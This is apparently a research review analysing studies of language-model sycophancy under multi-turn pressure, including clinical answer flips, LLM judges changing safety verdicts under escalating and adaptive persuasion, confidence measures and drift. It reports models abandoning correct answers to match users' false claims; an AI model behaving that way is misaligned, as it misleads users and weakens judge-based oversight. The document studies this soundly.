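Zhu and colleagues describe the flips under bare disagreement as short-lived because the model's answer differed from its original one in an average of 1.03 of the ten rounds. But that average appears to include the large majority of cases that never flipped. Dividing it by the flip rate gives about four and a half rounds away from the original answer in each case that did flip, with about four changes of answer along the way. The model went back and forth in these cases, so each spell away was short, but together they took up nearly half the rounds.

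When the user insisted on a specific wrong answer, the model typically switched once and didn't switch back. Flipped cases averaged just over one change and about six rounds away from the original answer. By the tenth round, 15.9% of the model's answers were wrong, nearly the same as the 16.0% that had ever flipped. Bare disagreement caused more flips, but only 13.4% of answers were wrong by the tenth round. An objection that names no alternative leaves the model without a particular answer to settle on.

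Zhu and colleagues conclude that continued pressure can gradually weaken a correct decision, because the first flip came at around rounds four to six. But a constant chance of flipping in each round would produce nearly the same timing. A total flip rate of 22.7% over ten rounds corresponds to about 2.5% per round, which would put the average first flip at round 5.3. If the pressure had accumulated, first flips would cluster in the later rounds and the average would be later. The average was 4.6 both under bare disagreement and with a named wrong answer. Only the plain "physician" message gave a later average, 5.95, and that is based on about 21 flips. These averages can't settle the question, since flips at both ends of the conversation would cancel out, but they don't support gradual weakening.

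In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its correct answers when a user named a wrong answer once, without an argument. Ten independent tries at that rate would change 11%, so repetition alone could account for most of the 16.0% found after ten rounds, though the wording differed a little and the comparison is rough. A single message with a plausible but fabricated clinical argument changed 31.2%, more than ten rounds of any kind of insistence did.

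None of the five repeated messages was a neutral request to answer again, so there is no way to tell how many flips would have happened without the disagreement. With a rate as low as 2.5% per round, those flips could be a large share of the total.

### From mild doubt to a tailored argument

*Jagged Judges* has such a baseline. The study tests nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the role of judges: models that classify or grade a piece of text, for instance as safe or unsafe. Across 14 judging tasks, trivial changes such as asking again or adding a random string altered only 2 to 9% of a model's verdicts. The researchers then applied six levels of pressure for ten turns, always against the judge's original verdict:

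- Level 1 asks whether the judge is sure and tells it to reconsider.
- Level 2 states the opposite verdict and gives an argument for it.
- Level 3 attributes such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience.
- Level 4 claims that three independent reviewers disagree, and gives an argument from each.
- Level 5 cycles through the first four in random order.
- Level 6 hands the job to another language model, which reads the conversation and writes each new message to attack the judge's latest reasoning.

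The table below gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. Any change counts on the two-way scale, but a verdict on the 1-to-5 scale normally has to move at least two places to count.

| Pressure | Two-way, turn 1 | Two-way, turn 10 | 1-to-5, turn 1 | 1-to-5, turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| 2. Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
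| 3. Expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| 4. Three reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| 5. Mixed | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| 6. Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

After ten turns of mild doubt, only 26.7% of verdicts were changed. If the doubt had kept its first-turn strength on the two-way scale, 78% would have flipped within those ten turns. Repeating a counterargument nine more times added less than five points. In the study's turn-by-turn curves, verdicts barely change after turn 2 at the first three levels of pressure, and the false consensus has no further effect after about turn 4.

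Mild doubt on the 1-to-5 scale is the exception. It changed 0.5% of verdicts at the first turn and 12.3% after ten turns. A constant 0.5% per turn would have reached only about 5%, so each later turn changed, on average, nearly three times as many verdicts as the first. *Jagged Judges* describes flips on this scale as gradual drifts, which is plausible because a judge can move from 4 to 3 without crossing the threshold for a flip, then cross it with one more step. A yes-or-no verdict would hide the first step. This is the best sign of accumulation in any of these experiments, and it suggests studies that record only flips may miss some of it.

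The adaptive persuader was the only form of pressure that kept changing verdicts in every turn. The share of verdicts held fell from about 80% after the first turn to around 50% after the tenth, a loss of roughly 5% of the remaining verdicts per turn, compared with about 20% in the first turn. A constant rate of loss could explain this later decline, without the pressure building up over turns. The adaptive persuader also made a new argument each turn, so this test differs from one in which a user keeps repeating the same objection.

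In the study's headline result, adaptive persuasion changed 62 to 91% of verdicts. This range is higher than anything in the table because a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. The range is across judging tasks, with rates averaged over the nine judges, although the paper presents it as if it applied to each judge.

The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the rates of changed verdicts. When they repeated one safety task with a random sample, the first five levels changed 12 to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuader did about equally well on both.

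### Flips that correct and flips that corrupt

*Jagged Judges* draws the same distinction as SycEval under different names. A flip is corrective if it moves towards the known correct label and corrupting if it moves away. Five of the paper's six datasets have known correct labels. At pressure levels 1 to 5, between 56 and 63% of flips were corrupting, and at level 6, 70% were. Corrective flips significantly outnumbered corrupting ones in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure level.

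The paper's conclusion that the judges' sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment doesn't follow from the percentages alone. A judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose 80 of 100 two-way verdicts are right, and pressure overturns 20% of the verdicts whether they are right or wrong. Then 16 right verdicts become wrong and 4 wrong ones become right, so 80% of the flips are corrupting. For the corrupting share to be only 60% with the same starting accuracy, the judge must reverse its wrong verdicts at more than two and a half times the rate of its right ones. Pressure would still lower its accuracy overall, but the judge would show some ability to tell good challenges from bad.

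Zhu and colleagues report the two rates separately, which avoids the problem. When a user gave GPT-4o the right answer along with a valid explanation, it corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers. With a fabricated explanation for a wrong answer, it abandoned 31.2% of its right ones. So the model did discriminate, though nowhere near well enough for a clinic. Part of the difference probably comes from its wrong answers being less firmly held to begin with, as it gave up 19.6% of them when the user named the right answer without any explanation. (DuET-PD, a benchmark for persuasion, also tests both directions.)

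### An apparent conflict

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite of all the results above. They tested five models that reason in writing about images. Multi-turn pressure produced less sycophancy than single-turn pressure on three of their four datasets: reading clocks, solving maths problems with figures, and answering questions that invite racial stereotypes. It produced more only on pathology images.

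The conflict comes largely from the word "multi-turn". In this study, it means that the model answers the question and then receives one message of pressure, while "single-turn" means that the wrong claim arrives with the question. The paper sometimes refers to repeated or sustained pressure, but the model never receives more than one such message. The multi-turn results are therefore comparable to the turn-1 columns of *Jagged Judges*, and they can't show whether further objections have any additional effect.

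The comparison tests whether having already answered makes a model less likely to accept the user's wrong answer. In the multi-turn version, the model's own correct reasoning is in the context when the user challenges it, and the model may stay consistent with that reasoning, as models seemed to do on Huang and Zhang's moral questions. In the single-turn version there is no earlier answer, and the model may treat the user's claim as part of the information supplied with the problem.

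This protection varies a lot. The dataset comparison measures reasoning sycophancy, which counts a case if the model's written reasoning concedes something to the user's claim, whether or not the final answer changes. On the pathology images, it rose from 63.6% when the claim was in the question to 71.1% when the user challenged the model later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 76.4% to 95.7%.

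Averaged over all five models, the share of final answers that adopted the user's wrong answer fell from 39.4% in single-turn cases to 36.8% in multi-turn ones. Without Grok 4.2, the average rose from 40.0% to 43.3%. Grok's rate fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, and Mistral Small 4's fell from 59.6% to 54.5%. The other three rates rose, Claude's by 11 points, Gemini 3 Flash's by almost 7 and GPT-5.4-Mini's by less than one.

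## Which part of the conversation moves the answer?

A user who replies "No, it's Canberra" both disagrees with the model and names another answer. The model's own earlier reply is also in the context, and Islam and colleagues' comparison suggests that it sometimes makes the model less likely to change its answer. Most pressure experiments change at least two of these three things at once, but a few recent ones vary them separately, mainly on short factual questions. In those experiments, a named answer largely determines the model's final answer. Disagreement alone makes the model less likely to keep a right answer and rarely leads it to correct a wrong one. The model's earlier replies tend to make it keep its answer.

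### Disagreement with and without a named answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked eight open models a short question and then sent one of several follow-up messages. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Most questions came from trivia and fact-finding sets such as TriviaQA, and some were school maths problems. The first turn was the same in every version, so any difference between versions in the second answer comes from the follow-up.

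The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. The table converts Tran's counts into percentages of each group.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | 0 | 4 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 7 |
| Disagrees, names no answer | 15 | 60 |
| States the correct answer | 70 | 8 |
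| Disagrees and gives the correct answer | 80 | 13 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 65 |
| Disagrees and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 25 |

Asking again or agreeing corrected almost nothing. When the user simply stated an answer, the model usually took it up, and it made little difference whether that answer was right (70%) or wrong (65%). (Most of the right answers "lost" after the user gave the correct one are artefacts of the automatic scoring.)

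When the user disagreed without naming another answer, the model gave up 60% of its right answers but almost never corrected its wrong ones. Tran writes in the abstract that answers almost never change in this case, but that is true only of corrections. Without a suggested answer, the model has many alternatives to choose from, and most of them are wrong.

In the table, the model abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user stated a wrong answer and 60% when the user only disagreed, but just 25% when the user did both. If the two had independent effects, the combination should have overturned the most answers. Perhaps an open dispute between two specific answers leads the model to compare them, which would also explain why the same kind of message with the correct answer fixed 80% of the errors. But the phrasing differed between versions, and Tran doesn't test this explanation. Bare disagreement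 also overturned more answers in Zhu and colleagues' clinical test, although the changes lasted longer when the user named an answer.

The main contrast also appeared when Tran tried 27 everyday rewordings. Those that named no answer corrected 2.6% of items on average, while those that gave the correct answer corrected 27.5%. These rates appear to be out of all 200 items, only 81 of which needed correcting. The contrast remained with hedged wording. "I think it's" followed by the correct answer corrected 29.5% of items, while "I think you might be off" corrected 4.5%.

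In every full-size comparison that Tran kept, the other models also corrected at least four times as many errors when the user gave the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed. Their responses to wrong answers varied much more. When the user disagreed and named a wrong answer, Llama-3-8B abandoned its right answer on 56 of the 200 TriviaQA questions, and Phi-4 on only 8. Yet when the user gave the correct answer, Phi-4 adopted it on 50 of the roughly 60 questions it had got wrong. Since Phi-4 accepted most true corrections and rejected nearly all false ones, a model can respond differently to the two.

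Some newer models also withstand bare disagreement far better than Qwen2.5-7B does. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models with lines such as "That's completely false", which name no alternative. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

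Dropping a claim was ten times as common as replacing it, as expected when the user names no alternative. Alnasser and colleagues didn't score whether the original claims were right, so some of the dropped ones may have been wrong. Also, a language model sorted the replies into these four groups, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 69% of them.

### Errors that a fresh chat doesn't fix

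Tran next took the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong at first, none of which it corrected when the user re-asked. Re-asking through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and re-asking through the tenth corrected three. A fresh chat with only the original question corrected none. When the user supplied the correct answer at the third turn, the model adopted it on 75 to 95% of the questions, depending on the phrasing.

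The fresh chat removes the model's earlier reply from its context. If that reply had been causing the model to repeat its error, the model should have answered correctly at least some of the time without it. It never did, so these errors don't seem to depend on the conversation. In a fresh chat, the answer depends only on the question and the model's weights, so the errors probably come from training. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned a wrong association that outweighs the right one.

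However, asking again in a fresh chat is a weaker test than it looks. Unless noted otherwise, Tran's models always picked the most probable next token, so a fresh chat should produce the same answer nearly every time. These errors can still be attributed to training, because the model made each one on the first turn, when there was no earlier reply to influence it. But the right answer might have been almost as probable as the wrong one. Checking this would require asking each question many times in fresh chats with random sampling switched on.

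The option to abstain didn't help much. The model took it on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

Tran ran two preregistered replications, with between 61 and 230 persistent errors from each of four models. Under the planned scoring, each message that left out the correct answer repaired less than 15% of the errors, a limit set in advance. Stating the correct answer repaired about 90% of the errors in three models and 72% in the fourth, Mistral-7B. Mistral's figure fell to 55% when another model scored the full replies, because these sometimes mentioned the correct answer only to reject it.

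The answer can also influence the model when it appears in retrieved text instead of a user's claim. In the second replication, Tran inserted one sentence from a question's source documents, presented as a retrieved note. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76% of the errors, compared with 2 to 12% for sentences that lacked it. When given sentences without the answer, Mistral-7B also kept only 30% of the answers it had previously got right. This test doesn't isolate the effect of naming the answer, because a sentence that contains the answer usually also gives some reason to believe it.

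### Four measures of confidence in one conversation

A model that repeats the user's answer hasn't necessarily changed its judgement. On two of the datasets, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B copied the user's wording exactly in 70 to 91% of their corrections, which is also what plain compliance would look like. Confidence might help to tell the two apart, so Tran took four measures of it from the same transcripts:

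- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Sequence likelihood is the average probability of the answer's tokens. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).
- The probe is a simple classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its first answer was right, and then left unchanged for later turns.
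- P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when it has to judge its own answer as true or false.

The next table gives the average change in each measure for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. In the two middle columns, the user also disagreed. The last column gives the chance, before and after the user named a wrong answer, that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

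| Measure | User asks again | User names a wrong answer | User names the correct answer | Right ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

When the user only repeated the question, the model's stated confidence fell but the likelihood it assigned to its answer rose, probably because an answer already in the context is easier to predict. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the conversation had made the model more or less sure, depending on which measure they tracked. Stated confidence also fell after the user gave the correct answers, even though accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%.

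P(True) gives the best hint of compliance. When the user named a wrong answer and the model gave up its right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Tran scores each measure against the answer from the same turn, so the model seems to have given a wrong answer and then judged it false. If the model had really changed its mind, it would have judged the new answer true. This evidence comes from only 30 questions in one model, and Tran interprets the drop more cautiously, as a response to contradiction.

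The fall in stated confidence didn't generalise across models. Among the models whose figures Tran trusted, only Qwen2.5-7B showed it after every type of message, and Phi-4's stated confidence went up. The measures also diverge in other models, but not in the pattern shown in the table.

Tran concludes that the probe, although trained to predict correctness, follows the answer that the model keeps. The probe's score rose when Qwen2.5-7B switched to the correct answer, but it also rose when the model kept a wrong one, which a measure of truth shouldn't do. The score fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

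At first, the rise in scores on persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. But the probe was scoring questions it had been trained on. On the main dataset, it separated right from wrong answers to those questions perfectly, so the wrong answers must have started with very low scores, which almost any change in the activations would raise.

Tran therefore retrained the probe and tested it only on questions it hadn't seen. The rise held clearly only for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.32 after re-asking. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.20 once Tran had cut stray text from the answers, a result that counts as support. The rise didn't hold for the other four models, and the score fell in two of them. Neither of the two hypotheses Tran had registered before the first experiment passed its test, and the confidence results are exploratory.

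### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Except in the fresh chats, Tran's models had their first answer in the context. Measuring that answer's effect requires removing it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using a task in which a model had to pick a city's correct latitude from two options.

After the first answer, a second prompt presented advice from a fictional language model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt also stated an accuracy for the adviser, from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it.

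Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the first answer, the model changed 39.2% of the time with that answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When the advice was blank and the first answer hidden, it changed roughly 12% of the time, estimated from the averages, which is the ordinary variation that any retest produces. Showing the first answer removed this variation completely, and the model never changed its answer.

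Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. In a trivial task, deciding which of two numbers is even, they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so its response evidently still depended on the question.

The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma favours an answer because it is its own. That is probably right, but the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have given Gemma less reason to rely on that model's answer.

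### How a model can cling to an answer and still overreact

Suppose a model is 75% sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is correct is now

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56.

Under Bayes' rule, the model should lose 19 points of confidence and stay with B. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lost on average 2.6 times as much confidence as the rule requires. In this example, a loss 2.6 times as large would lower its confidence in B from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch to A.

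With the first answer visible, the overreaction was still about twofold, a loss of 37 or 38 points in this example. But seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 points. It ends at 0.75 + 0.21 − 0.375, or about 0.59, so it keeps B with nearly the right degree of confidence. (The example applies average effects to a single case, and the real effects vary with the starting confidence.)

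These two errors can nearly cancel out. If nobody objects, only the boost from the visible answer applies, and the model looks stubborn and overconfident. If someone objects, the outcome depends on which error is larger. When its first answer was visible, GPT-4o changed it 0.7% of the time after blank advice and 83.8% of the time after opposing advice. Hiding the first answer raised the rate after opposing advice only to 87.9%, so seeing that answer barely made GPT-4o more resistant to contradiction.

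The overreaction is clearest when the advice is worthless. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its disagreement should not affect the answer. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more often than not whenever its confidence in that answer was below 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, Bayes' rule puts the switching point at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.7, while Gemma's switching points were 0.92 and 0.96.

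Agreement had no such effect, as supportive advice raised Gemma's confidence by only about 10% more than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry doesn't fit plain sycophancy, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well. They still consider training on human feedback a possible cause, since it may teach a model to defer too readily to anyone who objects.

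These figures may not apply to a user's objections, because the adviser in this experiment was another model with a stated accuracy. There were also only two options, so any disagreement named the other answer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Tran's follow-up messages do separate them, but the model's first reply stays in place throughout. Neither design varies all three of disagreement, a named answer and whether the model can see its first reply. For example, bare disagreement made the model abandon 60% of its right answers, but we don't know how many of those it would still have abandoned if its first reply had been hidden.

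### Early answers that later turns don't undo

A model's earlier replies can cause problems even when the user applies no pressure. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

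Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did not by itself cause the drop.

The model did worst when it answered early. On coding and maths tasks, conversations in which it first attempted a full solution in the first fifth of the turns scored an average of 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that the model fills in missing details with assumptions, then fails to discard them when the user supplies the real ones. The solutions also grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than when the user gave the whole task in one message.

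The comparison of early and late attempts shows only a correlation, since models may attempt some problems earlier than others. But each conversation ended as soon as the model got the answer right, so models that started early had more tries, which should have helped them.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the earlier turns lower the model's score. The simulated user restated every piece the model needed in one final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. But GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no conversation before it, so something in the earlier turns still lowered its score by about 14 points.

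Those turns contain both the user's messages and the model's replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed only the replies from maths conversations of this kind, and accuracy partly recovered. They also looked at real conversations, where another language model judged that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's responses were contaminated by an earlier reply. In one example, the user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting from the old method.

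Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length to rule out a general effect of long text. All 96 contaminated responses they retested were then free of contamination. This result is partly to be expected, because a response can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the responses would probably also have been uncontaminated if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

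The replies in these real conversations came from a public collection of ChatGPT logs, so GPT-5.2 apparently hadn't written them, but it still carried over their errors. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models stopped favoring an answer once the prompt credited it to another model. The effect may therefore depend on whether the conversation presents a reply as the model's own, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can also test this by replaying one model's conversation to another.

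Removing the model's replies isn't always possible. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a separate model works out the task from the user's messages alone and rebuilds the context from that. On three of four tasks from Laban and Hayashi's benchmark, the method achieved 55 to 84% of the improvement from leaving out the replies. A faithful summary of the whole history didn't achieve these gains, presumably because it preserves the model's mistakes. But when the model had to operate software tools over several turns, leaving out its replies reduced success to zero for every model tested.

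Laban and Hayashi advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat. This advice suits errors that began when the model guessed too early in the conversation. But a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors in Tran's study. Those models had the full question from the start, so a new chat only gave them the same question.

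## Does the shift last once the pressure stops?

Experimenters have three ways to test whether a shift lasts. They can continue the pressure and see whether the model keeps its new answer. They can stop the pressure and ask again after a washout, which is a run of neutral turns on other subjects. Or they can delete the persuasive text from the context and ask again. A washout leaves that text in place, and the model processes it again for every reply, so a shift that survives a washout may still depend on the text. In experiments so far, shifts mostly survive unrelated turns. Later instructions to disregard the pressure rarely undo them, but deleting the exchange usually does.

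Geng and colleagues did not measure whether the shift lasted. They repeated their questions right after the debate or the book, so their results don't show how GPT-5 or Grok 4 would have answered ten turns later.

### While the user keeps pressing

In Zhu and colleagues' clinical test, GPT-4o typically switched once to the wrong answer a user named and then stayed with it. Some newer models reverse their concessions more often. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models by pushing an answer on them up to three times. In 2,453 conversations, the model ended with that answer. It switched after the first push in 84.0% of these, after the second in 9.3%, and after the third in 6.6%.

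This count leaves out the many conversations in which the model gave way and then recovered. When the user's mood changed partway through, GPT-5.6-Luna had dropped 56.5% of its earlier concessions by the last turn, Claude Sonnet 5 55.9% and Grok 4.3 48.3%.

These recoveries don't show that the effect of pressure wears off, because the user's change of mood was a new input. On questions of personal choice, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the option being pushed 85% of the time at the second turn, when the user was joyful, and 30% at the third, when the user had turned to despair. When the user had been in despair all along, it endorsed the option 72% of the time at the third turn. The drop to 30% therefore seems to reflect the change of mood more than caution towards a desperate person.

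### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model in a long conversation drifts to a certain level and restoring forces keep it there. If the same were true of beliefs, a shift would tend to correct itself.

They measure drift by comparing a model with a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that receives the same conversation. At turn t, let q(y) be the probability the tested model gives to output y, and p(y) the probability the reference gives to it. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

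D(t) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they come apart. Dongre and colleagues then suppose that it changes from turn to turn as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction,

where g is the systematic tendency to drift or return, and the correction comes from reminders of the original goal. To estimate g, they fit a straight line to the change at each turn as a function of the current level:

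D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, high values of D tend to be followed by falls. The average change in D is zero where a + b·D = 0, so the estimated equilibrium is −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, so its estimated equilibrium was 20.4. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6.

| Model | Slope b, no reminders | Equilibrium | Slope b, reminders | Equilibrium |
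| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift under reminders, but the 70-billion-parameter model's equilibrium went up.

None of this measures a belief about a proposition. In one of the study's two settings, the tested models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and divergence reflects how well they keep to it. In the other, a model spends eight turns rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asks for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. The equilibria in the table seem to come from the rewriting task, since the simulated customers' average divergences were only 5.8 to 6.9. The user's conflicting requests get stronger during that task, so it can't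 show what happens after pressure stops.

The measure would also miss many belief shifts. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the tested model, so if a user persuaded both models of the same false claim, the divergence between them could stay the same.

### What a negative slope shows

A negative slope doesn't prove that there is a restoring force. Suppose the divergence is a constant m plus fresh random noise e(t) at each turn, with no memory of earlier turns. The change from one turn to the next is then e(t+1) − e(t). A regression of this change on the current level has the slope

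b = Cov(e(t+1) − e(t), e(t)) / Var(e(t)) = −1,

because e(t+1) is independent of e(t). The intercept a equals m, so −a/b is just the average. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, as a very tall father tends to have a shorter son, and nothing has to pull it down.

Three of the six slopes in the table are within 0.05 of −1. Independent noise also predicts a correlation of about −0.7 between the level and the next change. Dongre and colleagues cite correlations below −0.7 as support for restoring dynamics, but that is roughly what they would get without any. (Two of their six correlations are weaker than this.)

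There is also little data. All six rank correlations are values that seven data points can produce, which is consistent with using the seven changes in an eight-turn conversation. In a series this short, the estimated slope tends to be negative even if the values follow a random walk with no equilibrium.

The fall to 17.6 has a further problem, because the fitted equation implies that the divergence would never settle there. The equation multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b at each turn. With b = −2.44 the multiplier is −1.44, so a deviation of +1 becomes −1.44, then about +2.1, then about −3.0, and the swings around 17.6 keep growing. This fit contradicts the bound that Dongre and colleagues derive for their theory, which requires deviations to shrink.

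Some of the study's findings are better supported. Divergence didn't keep growing over the turns tested, and reminders reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6 to 12%. A second model rated how well the customers kept to their profiles and goals on a five-point scale, and its ratings were about 0.5 to 0.75 points higher with reminders. This is reasonable evidence that restating a goal helps a model keep to it. Chen cites the study to support the claim that propositional beliefs return to a single equilibrium, but the study didn't test that.

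### Eight unrelated questions later

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shift in a model's stated opinions lasts after the pressure stops. They asked a model to choose between two opposing claims, such as that university tenure should stay as it is or that it needs reform. They then presented an argument for the side it hadn't chosen and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time. Another language model wrote each argument as a single sentence of at most 28 words, using one of five tactics. One tactic, anchoring, opens with a demanding proposal and follows it with a milder one.

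The table gives the percentage of answers that changed and stayed changed, that changed but then changed back after the unrelated questions, and that never changed. Each cell appears to cover 196 trials.

| Tactic | GPT-4.1-nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 51.5 / 28.6 / 19.9 | 32.7 / 5.6 / 61.7 | 86.7 / 0.5 / 12.8 |
| Logical appeal | 63.3 / 21.4 / 15.3 | 42.3 / 3.6 / 54.1 | 71.9 / 0.0 / 28.1 |
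| Appeal to authority | 69.4 / 20.9 / 9.7 | 43.9 / 6.6 / 49.5 | 75.0 / 0.5 / 24.5 |
| Evidence | 68.4 / 20.9 / 10.7 | 45.9 / 3.1 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 19.4 |
| Urgency | 66.3 / 24.5 / 9.2 | 41.8 / 4.1 / 54.1 | 65.8 / 0.0 / 34.2 |
| Anchoring | 65.3 / 24.5 / 10.2 | 43.4 / 6.1 / 50.5 | 67.9 / 0.5 / 31.6 |

Most changes lasted through the eight questions. Of the answers changed with a persuasion tactic, about three-quarters of GPT-4.1-nano's stayed changed, as did about nine-tenths of Mistral's and nearly all of Llama's.

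The baseline makes these figures hard to interpret. Jeong and colleagues use the share of persisting changes to measure susceptibility to persuasion, but Llama changed its answer and kept the new one in 86.7% of trials without any persuasion tactic, more often than with any of the five tactics.

Without a persuasion tactic, Llama changed 87% of its answers when asked a second time, and GPT-4.1-nano changed 80%. Random variation can't explain a baseline this high, because it makes answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time. Something in the procedure must have been moving answers to the other side. Repeating the question may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Three follow-up prompts may also have contributed. Jeong and colleagues use them in their experiment on later behaviour, even in its neutral condition, to ask the model to commit to the target position, restate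 it and name a consideration it would apply. If the baseline trials included these prompts too, those trials weren't free of pressure.

One can still compare each tactic with the baseline at both points in time. Averaged over the five tactics, persuasion raised the share of changed answers in GPT-4.1-nano by 9 points immediately and by 15 points after the unrelated questions. In Mistral the increases were 10 and 11 points. In Llama, persuasion lowered the share by about 15 points both times. So the difference that persuasion made didn't shrink in any of the three models, although some individual answers went back. (The three categories leave no place for an answer that changes only at the last asking, which could affect this comparison a little.)

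The result also depends on a one-sentence description of the model's character at the start of the prompt. When the sentence described Mistral as neutral, concise and practical, 14.3% of its answers changed and stayed changed in the baseline condition, and 46.4% did with evidence. When it described Mistral as straightforward and focused on completing tasks quickly, the figures were 46.4% in the baseline condition and 39.3% with evidence. Each percentage comes from 28 trials, so some of the difference may be chance.

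The persuasive sentence remained in the context throughout. The washout period lasted eight short exchanges, which is brief compared with real chats, and all three models are small ones from 2024 and 2025.

### Later behaviour

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it carries out a task on another. Some GPT-4.1-nano agents first received a persuasive argument on a subject such as climate geoengineering, others a neutral text with the same number of turns, and others no prior conversation. The agents then wrote code or searched the web for information on a subject such as quitting smoking. The table shows the averages.

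| Measure | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web research: seconds | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research: websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: seconds | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

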